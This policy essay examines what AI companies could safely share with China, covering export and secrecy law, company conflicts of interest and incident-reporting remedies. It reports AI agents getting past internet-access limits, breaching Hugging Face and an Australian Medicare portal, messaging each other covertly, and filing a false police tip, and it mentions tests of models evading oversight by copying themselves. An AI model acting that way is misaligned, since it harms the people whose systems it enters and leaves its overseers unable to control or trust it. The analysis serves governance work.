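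American companies could narrow this gap without sharing their weights. For example, Chinese and American experts could agree on the testing software, and each side could write some of the tasks in secret. The company would then run the tasks on its model with both sides watching. Chinese experts would not have to trust tests chosen only by Americans, and the company would not know which tasks to prepare for. Export law and the risk of teaching people to build better weapons would rule out some tasks. The arrangement also couldn't reveal a second model the company had hidden, or prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested.

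Incident reports may be easier to believe than test results, because the country that suffers an incident already has some of the evidence. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, the power company's engineers would have records of when the agents arrived and what they touched. The engineers could check the American company's account against these records, as neighbouring states could check a notice of military manoeuvres under the Helsinki Final Act. If the account left out half the machines the agents had entered, the engineers would notice, and China would be much less likely to take the American company's next report seriously.

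## What companies can share without spreading dangerous knowledge or breaking the law

If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, the company's engineers would want to know how. A full answer from the American developer would help them repair the network, but it would also show them how to break into similar networks and reveal to the Chinese government what the newest American model can do.

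### Two kinds of leak

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines what American and Chinese experts can discuss at unofficial meetings without leaking sensitive information. It distinguishes two risks. "Proliferation" means spreading information about how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how strong a country's or developer's capabilities of this kind already are.

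A conversation can leak how to build a better model without leaking what a company's own models can do, or the reverse. An engineer who explains an unpublished training method helps the listener build a better model, even without describing what the company has built. If the engineer instead mentions that an unreleased model can hack into banks, the listener learns how capable the model is but not how to make one.

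Safety research can cause proliferation because some techniques make a model more useful as well as safer. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. Safety and performance are therefore harder to separate than participants in the 2023 Berkeley workshop suggested. Some topics carry less risk, such as detecting when a model behaves abnormally or preventing accidents when AI systems interact.

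It is harder to avoid revealing what a model can do, because listeners can infer a lot from an innocent remark. If a company says it has started testing whether its models can help someone make biological weapons, a Chinese expert may conclude that the models have become capable enough to need the test. News that the company has suddenly tightened its safeguards could lead the expert to the same conclusion. The expert may be wrong, and the Chinese government might act on the mistake.

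### How disclosure can speed up a race

A defence ministry that learns of a rival's powerful hacking model has a reason to demand one of its own. Developers in its country may then skip safety tests to deliver the model sooner. The rival may notice the hurry and rush too.

Researchers have modeled this formally, with conflicting results. In a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and knowing more about each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team with a long lead has room to be careful, but one that learns it is barely ahead has a strong reason to skip precautions. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found that disclosure adds danger only if a small lead greatly improves a team's chance of winning. Both models treat each developer as a single rational actor, which is a strong assumption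 about a large company.

Secrecy can also speed up a race if rivals imagine something worse than the truth. Guest and Williams speculate that governments with little information tend to overestimate each other, because security agencies plan for the worst. But ChatGPT surprised many governments, so they can underestimate too. Disclosure would calm a government that had overestimated its rivals, but it would alarm one that had underestimated them.

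Guest and Williams consider national security a stronger reason for caution than concerns about racing. If a government reveals that the AI in its power grid is unreliable, a rival learns where to attack. The risk also depends heavily on what is already public. An engineer at a meeting in Geneva reveals nothing new by repeating published test results, but could do real damage by describing an unannounced model.

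### Which disclosures are worth the risk

The table lists disclosures roughly from safest to most dangerous. The order is a judgement, and the details of a particular case could change it.

| What a company could share | How it would help a rival state | What could go wrong | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories and definitions | Both sides understand a warning in the same way | The choice of category may hint at a new capability | Publish |
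| Test methods | Its experts can criticise the test or run their own | Some methods draw out weapons knowledge | Publish the general design |
| Incident reports | It can contain the damage and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack | Details may show others how to repeat the attack | Send the basic facts at once, and technical details only to the victim |
| Summary results | It learns how serious the danger is | The results reveal how capable the model is | Use broad bands, and take more care with unreleased models |
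| Full test sets | It can repeat the test exactly | The questions and answers may contain dangerous knowledge, and developers could train models on them | Withhold where the subject is weapons |
| Security weaknesses | The owner of the system can fix them | Anyone else can exploit them | Tell only those who can fix them |

Test methods vary more in how safe they are to share than the table can show. Evaluators often use special prompts or extra training to make a model display the ability being tested. A rival could use the same techniques to get a model's help with a weapon. Guest and Williams therefore think it is safer to share methods for testing whether a model can evade human oversight, for example by copying itself to a server its developer does not control. A government would struggle to use that ability against another country. Even so, some of these methods could help developers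 build more capable agents.

The Frontier Model Forum, an American industry group, has published a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help people carry out cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score what a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, how easily people can use it and how easily they can find it. With a shared scale like this, a company could tell Chinese officials that it had fixed a jailbreak in the highest tier without describing the jailbreak. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

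### An example from biology

Imagine a company wants to know whether its new model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It recruits 100 volunteers with some knowledge of biology and asks them to plan a series of laboratory tasks. Half use the model with its safeguards off, and the other half use only the internet. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had the model.

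The company could safely tell a foreign government quite a lot about this experiment:

- the question it asked, and the number and background of the volunteers
- how long they had, and whether the safeguards were on
- who marked the plans, and whether anyone outside the company reviewed the work
- whether the model made little, some or a large difference, and how certain the company is
- what the company did next, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release

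A company should withhold the organisms, the tasks, the volunteers' plans, their conversations with the model and any prompts that worked especially well. The marking scheme is also dangerous, because it describes a good plan. A breakdown of results by task is dangerous too, because if the model helped most with one step, a would-be attacker could learn which difficulty the model can remove.

A large state has biologists who could probably write such tasks themselves. The bigger worry is that a document passed through several delegations will reach someone without that expertise. Companies take similar care when sharing material with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, Forum members have worked together on resources for reducing biological risks, including test data, and the Forum expects to share some material that is too sensitive to publish.

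Because of these omissions, the foreign government cannot check the report. It could, however, run its own experiment on the version of the model on sale, using its own volunteers and secret tasks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already rated American models for biological risk. If both experiments found that the model made a large difference, each side would have a reason to believe the other without seeing its tasks. If the results differed, neither side could easily tell whether the tasks, the volunteers or the safeguards caused the difference.

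### What American law allows

Under American export rules, a conversation can count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets most of the rules for civilian technology. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, current to August 2026, states that a company can release technology to a foreign person by talking or writing, in the United States or abroad. A release in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. OpenAI therefore had to consider these rules when Concordia AI visited in October, just as it would have before a trip to Beijing.

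The rules cover "technology", which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Even then, a company needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one. The rules probably don't cover a statement that a model failed a safety test, but they might cover an explanation of how to train the model to pass.

The rules also exempt most unclassified information that the company has published. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, this includes material on a public website or that people can freely distribute at a conference open to the interested public. Sharing information at a private meeting in Geneva would not count as publishing it. A company may therefore need a licence to explain an unpublished technique to a Chinese professor, even if it is free to post that technique online. The company could avoid needing a licence by publishing the technique before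 discussing it.

Another exemption covers work on technical standards that the participants intend to publish, as long as the technology is only lightly controlled. This makes shared definitions and test procedures some of the easiest things for American and Chinese engineers to work on together.

What a company can share also depends on who employs the listener. The US Entity List imposes strict export licensing on foreign organisations that the United States considers a security risk, according to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026). A government committee approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but the government had not published the entry by June 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026). The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, and WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026)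 reports that it added Alibaba and Baidu that month. Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself make exports illegal, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) explains, but it would make an AI company's lawyers more cautious.

Classified work sets a firmer limit. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear information. Staff who learn secrets through such work cannot share them abroad, even to build trust. The Atomic Energy Act also restricts information about nuclear weapons design, including information produced by private individuals.

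Competition law is mainly a problem when companies make agreements. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to restrain trade together, for example by fixing prices. Telling a competitor about a dangerous jailbreak is unlikely to violate the Act. A promise between OpenAI and DeepSeek to delay their next models would be much riskier, even if both made it for safety reasons. In the congressional testimony *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's director, Meserole (2026), asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under competition and export law. Until companies get that guidance, cautious lawyers will probably forbid some harmless conversations.

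Securities law also affects how publicly traded companies can share information. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD, a company that gives important nonpublic information to certain investors or market professionals must generally make it public too, unless they agree to keep it confidential. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to most diplomats. But news of a serious AI accident could move a share price, and anyone who traded on it could break insider-trading law. A company should therefore get a confidentiality agreement before sharing such news, or announce it publicly at the same time.

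### What Chinese law allows

Chinese participants also face legal limits. The Data Security Law of 2021 gives special protection to "important data", which a company generally cannot send abroad without a government security assessment. It also bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. Under rules from 2024, however, a company need not treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it to or have publicly classified the data that way. Data from academic cooperation can also be sent abroad freely if it contains no important or personal data, and a summary of test results might well qualify.

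Secrecy law is harder to plan around. China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, covers secrets in science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also protects documents and data related to national security and interests. A researcher in Shanghai may not know in advance whether these laws cover a particular finding, and could go to prison for guessing wrong. Researchers who stay silent at a meeting may therefore be worried about breaking the law rather than hostile.

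China's 2020 Export Control Law covers technical data and, like the American rules, can apply when someone in China gives controlled technology to a foreigner. The government has also used export controls against American firms. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes new measures from July 2026, after the Pentagon expanded its list.

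The strictest limits may be on sharing security flaws. Rules from 2021 bar people in China from giving details of undisclosed flaws in software or network equipment to foreign organisations, except the product's maker. A maker that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. If Anthropic privately warned a Chinese software firm about such a flaw, it should assume the Chinese government would soon know. That may be acceptable if a fix is ready, but dangerous if American hospitals use the same software.

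### Why the Frontier Model Forum stops short of China

American companies have already solved some of these problems among themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025, all six signed an agreement to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them as weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to gain unauthorised access or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

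By February 2026, the Forum's members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had set up legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. It reports that the information helped members make their models safer, but it gives no example of a danger this averted.

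No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, though its published criteria don't exclude companies by nationality. The Forum's *Membership* requires a firm to show that it can build or deploy frontier models, to publish guidelines for managing their risks, to have a review process that can delay a release, and to support the Forum financially for at least three years. DeepSeek could probably meet the technical requirement.

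The larger obstacle is that members use the Forum partly to defend themselves against Chinese firms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that members share information through the Forum to detect distillation. In Senate testimony that April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to distill its models. An American company is unlikely to tell the firms it accuses of running such accounts how it detects them. It would also be reluctant to give those firms jailbreaks for its own models, since these could unlock the abilities it is trying to protect.

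The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. A Chinese firm seems an unlikely first choice. A separate exchange with Chinese firms, limited to definitions and incident notices, would be more realistic because American companies would not have to reveal how they detect copying.

### Whether safe information is too bland

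One fair objection is that companies can safely share little of interest. Chinese officials can already read a company's published definition online, and a company with a dangerous secret model could recite it as easily as an honest one. Guest and Williams acknowledge that several of their safer topics would be more productive if participants could discuss unpublished findings. Some American policymakers also complain that China demands concessions merely for agreeing to talk, so even an unproductive meeting could require them.

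The objection is strong when a company wants to reassure a rival about a particular model, because the details that might persuade the rival are often the ones the company must withhold. Drug companies similarly feared that inspectors would take their most valuable microbes.

Agreed definitions would help officials understand a warning quickly. If an American company warned of "loss of control", Chinese officials would need to know within minutes whether it meant a chatbot that ignored an instruction or a thousand agents spreading through the internet, so the two sides would have to agree on the words beforehand. American, Chinese and other experts are already doing related work together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could check each other's AI safety commitments.

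Incident notices are valuable mainly because they are fast. The basic facts are which systems the agents have entered, when they started, whether they are still active and whether anyone ordered the attack. These facts would not help anyone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes a report to the authorities, which follows an incident, from the response, which happens in real time and includes those affected. A foreign victim needs to be part of the response. A company could send the facts through its own government, perhaps using the proposed US–China notification mechanism, and let engineers on both sides discuss the repair under terms their governments had already approved.

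The notices of military exercises that states exchanged under the Helsinki Final Act were dull, but neighbouring states still found them useful. An AI incident notice could be equally plain, but it would have to arrive much faster. If a company asks its lawyers what it may tell China only after its AI agents have escaped, the notice will probably come too late.

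## The companies' conflicts of interest and proposed remedies

A company may be free to tell a foreign government about a dangerous model and still prefer not to, because it must consider its investors, competitors, home government and reputation. Some of these pressures encourage it to play down a danger and others to exaggerate one, so an official in Beijing cannot correct for them by discounting all the company's claims equally.

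### Investors and spending commitments

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The base offering came to about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). In a filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, and the company can pay for them only if it grows enormously.

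This gives Anthropic a reason to keep quiet about faults in the models it sells now, but much less reason to keep quiet about how powerful its models are or how dangerous future ones might be. A model that worries the Security Council is presumably capable, which may appeal to investors. A foreign official should therefore expect a company with these incentives to exaggerate its general claims about AI and underreport specific failures. The speeches of September 2026 fit this pattern, with many warnings and few test results, although an honest executive with a few minutes to speak might have said much the same.

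Selling shares also puts some pressure on a company to be candid, because American investors can sue if its offering documents leave out something important. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a report that Anthropic published on 9 October, less than six weeks before the sale, about unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites. Anthropic may have been acting out of honesty, even though bad news could hurt the sale, or its lawyers may have wanted the news out before anyone bought shares. For a diplomat, the legal motive is almost the more reassuring one, because the legal duty will still exist when the management changes.

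The companies can reply that caution has already cost them money. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused training for two weeks on models it meant to release and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause must have cost money, but two weeks is not long, and people abroad cannot check that the computers were idle. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed an open letter by 1,224 employees of frontier companies, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure". The companies deserve credit for admitting this, but they remain under that pressure.

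### Rules that suit some companies better than others

The common tests that OpenAI and Anthropic requested at the Security Council would suit rich companies with closed models, and both firms gain if governments see downloadable models as the main danger. Hugging Face gains if governments believe the opposite. These interests would probably lead the closed-model companies to emphasize what criminals could do with downloadable models, and Hugging Face to emphasize the harm that closed models do.

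This suspicion already affects diplomacy. Pakistan warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched with 29 countries in July 2026. The organisation promises to share AI with the developing world. If Anthropic drafted a testing standard, its members would probably ask which of their own developers the standard would shut out.

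Hugging Face has been fairly careful with its main evidence, that the safeguards on closed models hindered its defence in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that this was no argument against safeguards on closed models, and the company sent its complaint to the providers without naming them. It did name Anthropic's Opus and Fable models in a longer report later that month. The episode still served its interests. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI to release details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

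The closed-model companies can reasonably reply that strict rules need apply only to developers of the most capable models. That would protect a small start-up but do less for a company like Moonshot, which gives away models close to the frontier. Moonshot could not comply with a rule requiring developers to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, because it cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded. Neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face is neutral on whether open models should face such a rule. Tests by government institutes, such as the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, are a better guide than either company to how dangerous a particular open model is.

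### Loyalty to a home government

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A company with such a contract usually cannot tell people abroad how the armed forces use its models, which may be what those people most want to know. The company also has a reason to present its own country as the safest place for powerful AI.

Export controls create a similar difficulty. Amodei has long supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests in Washington. When Anthropic warns that Chinese AI is dangerous, an official in Beijing hears a company arguing for a policy that holds back its competitors. Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax copied its models may well be accurate, but it would also help Anthropic if it were false, so a listener should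 ask for the account records behind it.

Anthropic can answer that its views on China have cost it business, since in 2025 it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership. In February 2026, it also refused Pentagon terms that would have let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued. A Chinese official could take some comfort from the refusal, but would also notice the consequences, and might doubt that Anthropic or its competitors would take such a risk on behalf of foreigners.

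Chinese companies have greater obligations to their state than American companies do. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Americans should therefore assume that anything they tell DeepSeek's engineers could reach Chinese intelligence, and that those engineers will not volunteer information about failures that embarrass the authorities. American firms also receive secret surveillance orders, as Chinese participants might point out, but they can challenge their government in open court. It is hard to imagine DeepSeek doing so.

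These loyalties do the least harm when both governments want the same fact known. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese network by accident, the company and the White House would both want Beijing to believe it was an accident. But they would also want Beijing to believe this if the intrusion had been deliberate.

### Who decides what safety staff may say

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

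The researchers give a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) summarises. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

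Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the three disclosed, and the three have an obvious interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. But the effect on an international exchange may be the same either way. Briefing an outside evaluator and coordinating with competitors resemble what a company would ask its representative at a security forum to do. Anyone OpenAI sends to Geneva will know that three colleagues lost their jobs after doing that kind of work, and will probably say less.

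Former OpenAI staff had complained about this sort of control before. In Fortune (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AI risk, and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who favoured cooperation with China on safety, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Until 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the requirement once it became public.

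OpenAI then announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company and publish independently, within agreed limits. This is OpenAI's best evidence against the suggestion that it wanted to silence METR, though the company still decides which of its own employees may speak.

Control of this kind removes bad news and leaves good news alone, so it biases what a company reports towards reassurance.

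### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development on its own. They counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

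Anthropic had argued in February that stopping on its own would help nobody if its competitors continued. This is a serious argument. The signatories also held different views, ranging from those of safety researchers to those of people who want AI to develop faster. The statement does not show that Anthropic has misreported a test.

Anthropic publicly committed to pause under certain conditions, then changed its mind when the commitment became expensive. This gives foreign governments reason to doubt company promises that no one enforces. If Anthropic told China that it would report every serious incident within a day, Chinese officials could fairly ask whether it would still do so if its financial results were poor.

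### Three incidents and how long the victims waited

How a company behaves after its model does something wrong is better evidence of its candour than any statement of principle. Three incidents from the summer of 2026 allow a comparison of such behaviour.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had not known either. Its staff saw signs in their own systems over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the company came forward on 21 July.

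Taken alone, OpenAI's disclosure looks fairly good. The company owned up within about three days of finding the evidence, and Delangue said he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But OpenAI had little choice, because Hugging Face had already gone to the police with a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and somebody might soon have traced them to OpenAI.

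The second case began in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent researching Australian healthcare costs reached non-public parts of a government service that publishes Medicare statistics. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) describes how OpenAI's and the government's accounts differ. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. Neither side has found evidence that it reached patients' records.

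Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September, the day Sam Altman asked the Security Council for fast and accurate incident reporting. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticised OpenAI's response, and *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026) adds that he raised his "extreme concern" with Altman and questioned the delay. OpenAI waited 84 days after the June incident to tell Australia, so it did so in late August at the earliest, when it had already spent weeks reviewing its agents' activity.

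The third incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and Claude filled in a form there, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic found out more than two months later. The company told the police on 7 October. They searched their records and found the tip, which the website had marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

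| Incident | Who discovered it | How the victim learned which company was involved | Time from the start of the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 9–13 July | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI's announcement on 21 July | 12 days |
| Access to Australian health statistics, June | OpenAI | A notice from OpenAI | 84 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Anthropic, after more than two months | A notice from Anthropic on 7 October | 81 days |

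The victim waited least to hear from Anthropic in the one case where it noticed the damage itself. Where the victim had noticed nothing, it waited almost three months. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the problem, since it cannot have known for more than about 19 days before it called the police. Nationality does not seem to have mattered much, because an American police force and an allied government waited about equally long. But none of the three victims was Chinese, and Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved American agencies, so a rival state could expect the company's own government to hear first.

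### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI looks better in the July timeline than in the months before it. Casar (2026), a letter to Altman from the Texas congressman Greg Casar, draws on reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published in late August. Agents first got past OpenAI's limits on internet access on 26 May, eight weeks before the company said anything in public. Its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the tests continued both times.

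In a letter a week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 messages on an abandoned German website, which agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used to communicate for weeks (Blumenthal 2026). The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of this by June and taken steps to cut off access. If so, OpenAI knew about an incident on somebody else's property and said nothing until outsiders discovered it, which would count against its candour far more than anything it did in July. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

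Both letters come from politicians who want stricter rules, and Blumenthal is promoting a bill that would require independent audits. The letters also differ on the limits of the outside investigation. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, says OpenAI provided data on a single week, while Casar says the investigators had six days of supervised access to records from 26 June to 13 July. By either account, the investigators could not examine the messages that agents had been exchanging since May.

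OpenAI did publish a good deal that embarrassed it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) notes that the company's August account revealed gaps in its own monitoring and governance. OpenAI also let METR and another research group, Redwood, publish their findings. Axios reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have made Anthropic's easier, perhaps unintentionally. Supporters of a company channel hope disclosures would have the same effect between countries.

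### Whether Cold War scientists were any freer

A defender of the companies could point out that almost nobody in the earlier exchanges was disinterested. Soviet delegates answered to their government, some Americans stayed close to the White House, and the NRDC was a campaigning group that wanted a test ban. Chemical manufacturers helped to design inspections partly to protect their exports. If the exchanges had excluded everyone with an interest in the outcome, very little information would have passed between rivals.

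A company does not have to be neutral to be listened to, but its interests are easier to allow for when they are stable and well known. Everyone expected Soviet physicists to favour Soviet positions, so it was significant when Soviet scientists brought a paper to Florida that contradicted Gorbachev. An AI company's interests are harder to follow. In September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and in November his company asked investors for $81 billion to help it grow. Both positions may be sincere, but a foreign official would have trouble predicting which will shape the company's next report.

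Another difference is that many employees of AI companies own shares whose value could fall after one bad test result, whereas the personal wealth of a seismologist in Kazakhstan did not depend on what the seismometer recorded.

The Soviet doctors' account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak showed that an honest witness can mislead others. An exchange with AI companies therefore needs rules that work even when a speaker is sincere but badly informed.

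### Promising to publish before the results are known

Selective reporting is probably the easiest of these biases to reduce. Before testing a new model, a company would give an outside body a plan listing the tests, conditions, computing budget and publication date. It would then have to publish every result, at least in broad terms, and the outside body would announce any that were missing.

Medical researchers have tried registering their main outcome in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), compared large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when registration was not required, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but its size suggests that researchers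 had been choosing which results to emphasise.

OpenAI made a loose promise of this kind in July 2026. A spokesperson said in Fortune (2026) that the company would publish a technical report once its review of the Hugging Face attack was complete, with oversight from its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI published the report in late August, as promised, but it had not committed to any particular contents. Casar listed many things the report left out, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission and what instructions the agents had received.

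A deposited plan would mainly counter the financial motive to hide bad results. A company could still choose easy tests, or try tests privately and register the ones its model passed. Letting Chinese and American experts each add a few tests would help with the problem of easy tests, and depositing the plan before training finishes would make it harder to try tests privately first.

### Who pays, who chairs and who attends

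Casar complained that OpenAI had "hand-picked" the people who investigated it. A company that pays for an international meeting can exert similar influence by keeping awkward subjects off the agenda and no longer inviting a critic. To remove this influence, a foundation could pay instead, as in the 1980s, and independent chairs, one from each side, could set the agenda together.

Funding that is independent of the AI companies is harder to find than it may seem. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, were also early investors in Anthropic. Even if they have no wish to influence anyone, a Chinese participant could reasonably ask whether people at a meeting they funded would criticise Anthropic as freely as they would criticise its competitors. The organisers could publish their funders' shareholdings, or combine money from several countries so that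 no single donor could end the meetings by withdrawing.

Mixed delegations mainly address the companies' conflict of interest over rules. If Anthropic, Hugging Face and an academic attended together, the other two could immediately offer an informed objection to Anthropic's claims about the dangers of open models. The July attack shows how much a second source can add. Forlini contrasts Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI published the next day. Yet those bullet points included an important detail that Hugging Face had left out, and Hugging Face had to correct its account of another company's role in the incident.

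The members of a mixed delegation may still share a bias. American companies that disagree about open models could agree that foreigners should not hear about military contracts, or that nobody should be legally liable for what an AI agent does. A delegation reduces national bias only if its members come from more than one country. For example, an American and a Chinese laboratory could present joint results, with each free to say where it disagreed.

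### Protecting staff who disagree

Protections for dissent address a company's control over its employees, which changing who funds or chairs an exchange does not. A company joining an exchange could agree to let any of its technical participants attach a separate opinion to the report, and not to punish them for doing so.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids companies from punishing certain safety staff for raising catastrophic dangers with the authorities or with managers. The law was not written for conversations with foreign scientists, and an employee who took a concern directly to a Chinese professor could also break export law. It would be better to let employees take a disagreement to the chair of the exchange, who would have clearance from both the company and its government to hear it.

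The OpenAI dismissals suggest that someone other than the employer should decide in advance what information is sensitive, perhaps with a written list of permitted subjects. OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, and Balesni says he removed the sensitive information. A protection that covers only "non-sensitive" information does little for employees if their employer can decide afterwards what was sensitive. A written list would also protect the company from an employee who really was careless.

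Dissenters' opinions would help a foreign listener judge how settled a company's conclusions are, even though dissenters can be wrong and some will have grudges. Protection for dissenters is much harder to imagine in a Chinese company, where an employee who contradicted the official position abroad might have to fear the state more than the employer. Silence from Chinese participants would therefore still be hard to interpret.

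### Legal duties to report

When the law requires a company to report incidents, the company can no longer choose whether to admit them, and investors and public relations staff lose much of their influence over disclosure. Three American states have passed such laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

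California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The behavior of OpenAI's agents may have met parts of this definition, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it met all of it, especially the requirement of a higher risk of catastrophe. By the same reasoning, the Australian and Philadelphia incidents would be even less likely to qualify.

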